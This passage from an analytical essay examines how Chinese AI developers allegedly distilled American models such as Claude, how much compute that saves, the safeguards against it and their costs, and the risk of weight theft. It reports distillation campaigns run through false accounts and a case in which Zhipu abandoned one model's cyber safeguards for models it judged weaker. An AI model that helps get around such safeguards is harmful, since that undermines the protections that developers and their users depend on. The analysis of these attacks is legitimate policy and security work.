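| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
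| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The exchange counts don't measure how many training examples each developer obtained. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, while Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of theirs to answer their own customers. The counts also depend on what Anthropic could detect. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a June letter to two senators in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators linked to Alibaba. The far higher total for May to July could mean that Alibaba's use accelerated, that Anthropic later found more of it, or both.

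Even these volumes are small for a large AI service. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If each took 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the range Lambert uses, that would be 30 to 75 billion tokens a day. OpenAI's API was processing that much every two to five minutes in March 2026. A company could halve the share of its compute that serves customers and still process more than enough tokens for a rival to copy its model.

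Other American developers have made similar accusations. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning at the time of R1's release, and in September 2026 it accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Google published a tracker of such threats in 2026. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). The agencies said Chinese firms had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

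The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Alibaba had not answered the Global Times by late June. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound". In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too. Tian told them that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

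Some of the evidence comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 of them, including papers, patents and company disclosures, and NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports the findings. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The project confirms that Chinese researchers train on the outputs of American models, but at a tiny fraction of the scale that Anthropic alleges.

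### How much of the rivals' progress it explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert is closer to the second view. He estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all from MiniMax and Moonshot. The Olmo 3 project used about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage of training, so he thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model. But he didn't think distillation was a crucial factor in what these companies could do after pre-training, and he doubted that anyone could easily express its effect in months. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible,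 but that judgement is out of date because, by Anthropic's count, DeepSeek used 80 times as many in two weeks of July.

Lambert argues in his later post that distillation is becoming less important. It mostly helps at the start of post-training, particularly when a developer enters a field where it has no good examples of its own. The long process of filtering, further training and reinforcement learning that follows now accounts for more of the final result. He also thinks Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model in the summer of 2026, probably came out too late to have been distilled into Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

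Beren, whose company Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, adds that Chinese developers have alternatives. They could pay experts in mathematics, medicine and finance to write out solutions, as American companies do, but they use models because models are cheaper and easier to manage. DeepSeek also showed in its R1 paper that reinforcement learning could produce a reasoning model without any starting examples, though less efficiently.

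Although distillation is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, it can still save a lot of compute. Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts before distillation and once in ten afterwards. In 10,000 attempts, it now produces 1,000 successes to learn from instead of ten. Without distillation, a developer with plenty of chips could make more attempts, but a developer short of chips might have to give up on the problem.

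Both sides also have interests at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, and it used the February accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Lambert and Beren work on models that could face restrictions if governments acted against distillation in general.

Epoch AI asked whether distillation helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot, since a technique that helped everyone equally would leave the gap unchanged. The gap is wide. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's evidence on what distillation saves is patchy:

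- Students trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and over a hundred times less on MATH.
- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its method, so Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit.
- People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons, although the small model does much worse on some tests.

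Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer come close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If the leader has 100 chips, a rival has 10, and distillation saves a factor of three, the rival can do what would otherwise take 30 chips. This saving applies only to matching what the model being distilled can already do. To overtake the leader, the rival has to find its own improvements with only 10 chips.

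### The lag of open models

Epoch AI also charts how far open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Many of the open models come from the Chinese companies accused of distillation. The lag has stayed roughly constant, but it may not be a good measure of how fast knowledge leaks.

A steady lag between the leaders and their rivals does not show how much distillation helps the rivals. If the lag is four months, it might have been five months without distillation, or ten. Distillation could have little effect, with both groups improving at the same pace, or it could be offsetting the leaders' growing advantage in compute, which would otherwise have widened the gap. Epoch AI attributes the stable gap between American and Chinese models mainly to a compute gap that it guesses has not changed much.

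The lag is also hard to measure. Lambert thinks Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look a little closer than they are. The chart also leaves out models that companies use only internally. If a leader keeps a model to itself for three months before release and an open model matches it four months after release, the open developers are seven months behind the leader. By withholding its models for longer, the leader could increase its true lead without changing the public lag.

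In *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, Stan (2026) writes that ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro performed poorly for the compute that went into it, as one would expect if distillation saves compute. But it thinks the same of xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether the company had distilled from OpenAI. Both companies seem to have used compute inefficiently despite opposite policies on distillation, so other differences between developers may matter more.

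### Rivals that use the agents in their own research

A rival can also buy the leader's agents and have them do AI research. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, create practice environments for reinforcement learning and study model designs. Zhipu had Claude grade outputs, select training data and write tasks and tests. SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic does not estimate how much this sped up the companies' research.

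Using a released model's agents could help a rival more than distilling the model during a takeoff, because the rival benefits as soon as it starts using them. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's older model doubles the pace of its algorithmic progress, and the unreleased Agent-2 triples it. If OpenBrain sold Agent-2, a rival whose own model was as good as the older one could make algorithmic progress up to 50% faster without training a new model.

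The agents a rival buys also run on the seller's chips. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, research agents use 6% of OpenBrain's compute. A rival with a tenth of OpenBrain's compute would need 60% of its chips to run as many equally demanding agents. If it bought their work from OpenBrain, it could use those chips for experiments. It would still have far fewer chips for experiments than OpenBrain, which uses 35% of its compute for that purpose. Many of the agents would therefore have to wait for results. A rival with nearly as much compute as OpenBrain would gain much more from the same purchase.

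Anthropic tried to limit this use when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the model's system card, a long document about its safety, disclosed that Anthropic would send some requests related to advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling the user. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the switch visible to users, but it kept the restriction (Willison, 2026). Such a rule is hard to apply well because a request to speed up a training program might come from a rival, a university or a company building a small model for its own accounts department.

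### What a release reveals without anyone copying it

Rivals also learn from a release which approaches work. Before it, they may divide their researchers among ten ideas, nine of which will fail. Once a competitor shows that the tenth works, they can all concentrate on it. OpenAI's o1 seems to have had this effect. Several developers released reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

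Epoch AI doubts that this kind of imitation makes up for a tenfold difference in compute. A rival that understood a new method on the day of release might still need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy a finished training recipe. Leaders also learn from their rivals, especially through open models and published papers.

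Withholding a model delays this kind of learning but may not prevent it, because rivals may need only a hint that an approach worked. Researchers talk to one another and change employers, and a company that wants to impress investors has to tell them something about its progress.

### Protections and their cost

Developers can make distillation harder without taking a model off the market. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning and gives users a summary. It looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, can require users to prove their identity, and bans accounts it links to distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that requests to Fable 5 that looked like distillation went to a weaker model. Anthropic told users from the start when this happened.

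In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* claimed that new measures had cut the data rivals collect by around 90% to 99%. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that this estimate comes from Anthropic's own evaluations, and that the company doesn't know how long the measures will work against new techniques.

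A reduction of 90% to 99% may still leave a large operation with enough data. Alibaba would have between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges over three months. Lambert puts typical datasets for the first stage of post-training at around a million prompts, and Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, which would be 400,000 exchanges at 10,000 tokens each. Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges would shrink to between 4,000 and 40,000, which is much more likely to be too few. The remaining data would also have to include the reasoning and cover the right tasks, so even Alibaba might have less usable data than these totals.

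Paying users bear some of the cost. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that developers who change earlier parts of a conversation now get an error on some models, unless they let the API discard the affected reasoning. Discarding it can greatly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for. Some customers have had to rewrite their software. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some requests it blocks.

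According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. But an agent may send 100 requests during one task. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, almost one task in ten would have at least one request blocked. Errors probably cluster in unusual kinds of work, so most customers would notice nothing, while a few, perhaps including AI researchers, would encounter them often.

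Turning away distillation traffic seems to have cost Anthropic a modest amount of revenue. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. If the total was 5 trillion tokens, at 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 prices Anthropic gave up between $75 million and $375 million, compared with revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. While compute is short, it can also sell the same capacity to other customers.

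Terms of use are a weaker protection. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, but Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says companies have rarely enforced such rules. American startups and research groups also train on the outputs of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Strict enforcement would hurt many of them but do little to deter a developer in China that already uses false accounts.

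By May 2026, a bill on distillation had passed a committee in the US Congress and an executive order had called for action. Export controls still didn't cover unauthorised distillation in late June, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. In November, Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic argues that such limits also hinder distillation, because large-scale distillation takes advanced chips. Lambert thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to restrict distillation.

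Restricting access to selected customers is a stronger protection. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. It could have missed some, but the contrast with the Opus models is large. Safeguards on a public model can also help in a particular field. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, then gave up and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. But one company's caution offers limited protection, since Zhipu could get what it wanted elsewhere.

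Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the blog Interconnected, expects delayed or restricted releases to set Chinese developers back only temporarily, with the independent ones affected most. He has also suggested that letting some distillation continue might help the leaders, because rivals that rely on it won't learn the techniques they need to get ahead. His argument is reasonable for a ten-year competition, but a temporary setback for rivals may be all the leader needs in a nine-month takeoff.

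### Theft of an unreleased model

Withholding a model doesn't stop a rival from stealing it. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 a month after OpenBrain decides not to release it.

Stealing a model's weights gives a rival much more than distilling the model does. With the weights, China can run Agent-2 itself, train it further and remove its safeguards, and OpenBrain can't cut off its access. China also avoids the loss of ability that distillation causes. China still needs enough chips to run the model and test its own ideas, and having the weights doesn't automatically teach it how to train the next model.

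Selling a model may make theft somewhat easier, because each additional place that holds the weights needs protection. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service. A company that runs a model only in a few secure data centres has less to defend. But during a takeoff, an internal model that triples the pace of research would be the most valuable thing a rival could steal, so the company would have to spend heavily on security whether or not it sold the model.

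### How to measure the leak

A controlled experiment could measure how much compute distillation saves. A developer would take two copies of the same base model, train one on a set of the teacher model's reasoning, and then put both through the same reinforcement learning. If the copy without the teacher's data needed three times as much compute to reach the same results on a wide range of new tasks, distillation would have cut the compute needed at that stage to a third. Repeating the test with a weaker teacher would show how much a company could reduce rivals' savings by selling only its second-best model. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than rivals had collected, but its September report doesn't give the size of those gains.

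Anthropic's new protections also provide a way to test how much rivals gain from Claude's data. If the protections work as well as Anthropic claims, models that Alibaba and Moonshot begin training after October 2026 should fall further behind. Researchers could compare them with ByteDance's models, which the new chip limits would also affect. If the accused companies' lag grew by three months and ByteDance's by one, the loss of Claude's data might account for the other two months. This estimate would be too low if the companies had stored enough data beforehand or switched to training on another model's outputs.

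A developer could measure what rivals gain by using the agents in research, which neither test would do, by giving some of its own teams the newest model and others one that is three months older, chosen at random. It could then compare how much each team reduced the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard. The difference would also show how much a three-month delay in release would slow a rival that had no comparable model of its own.
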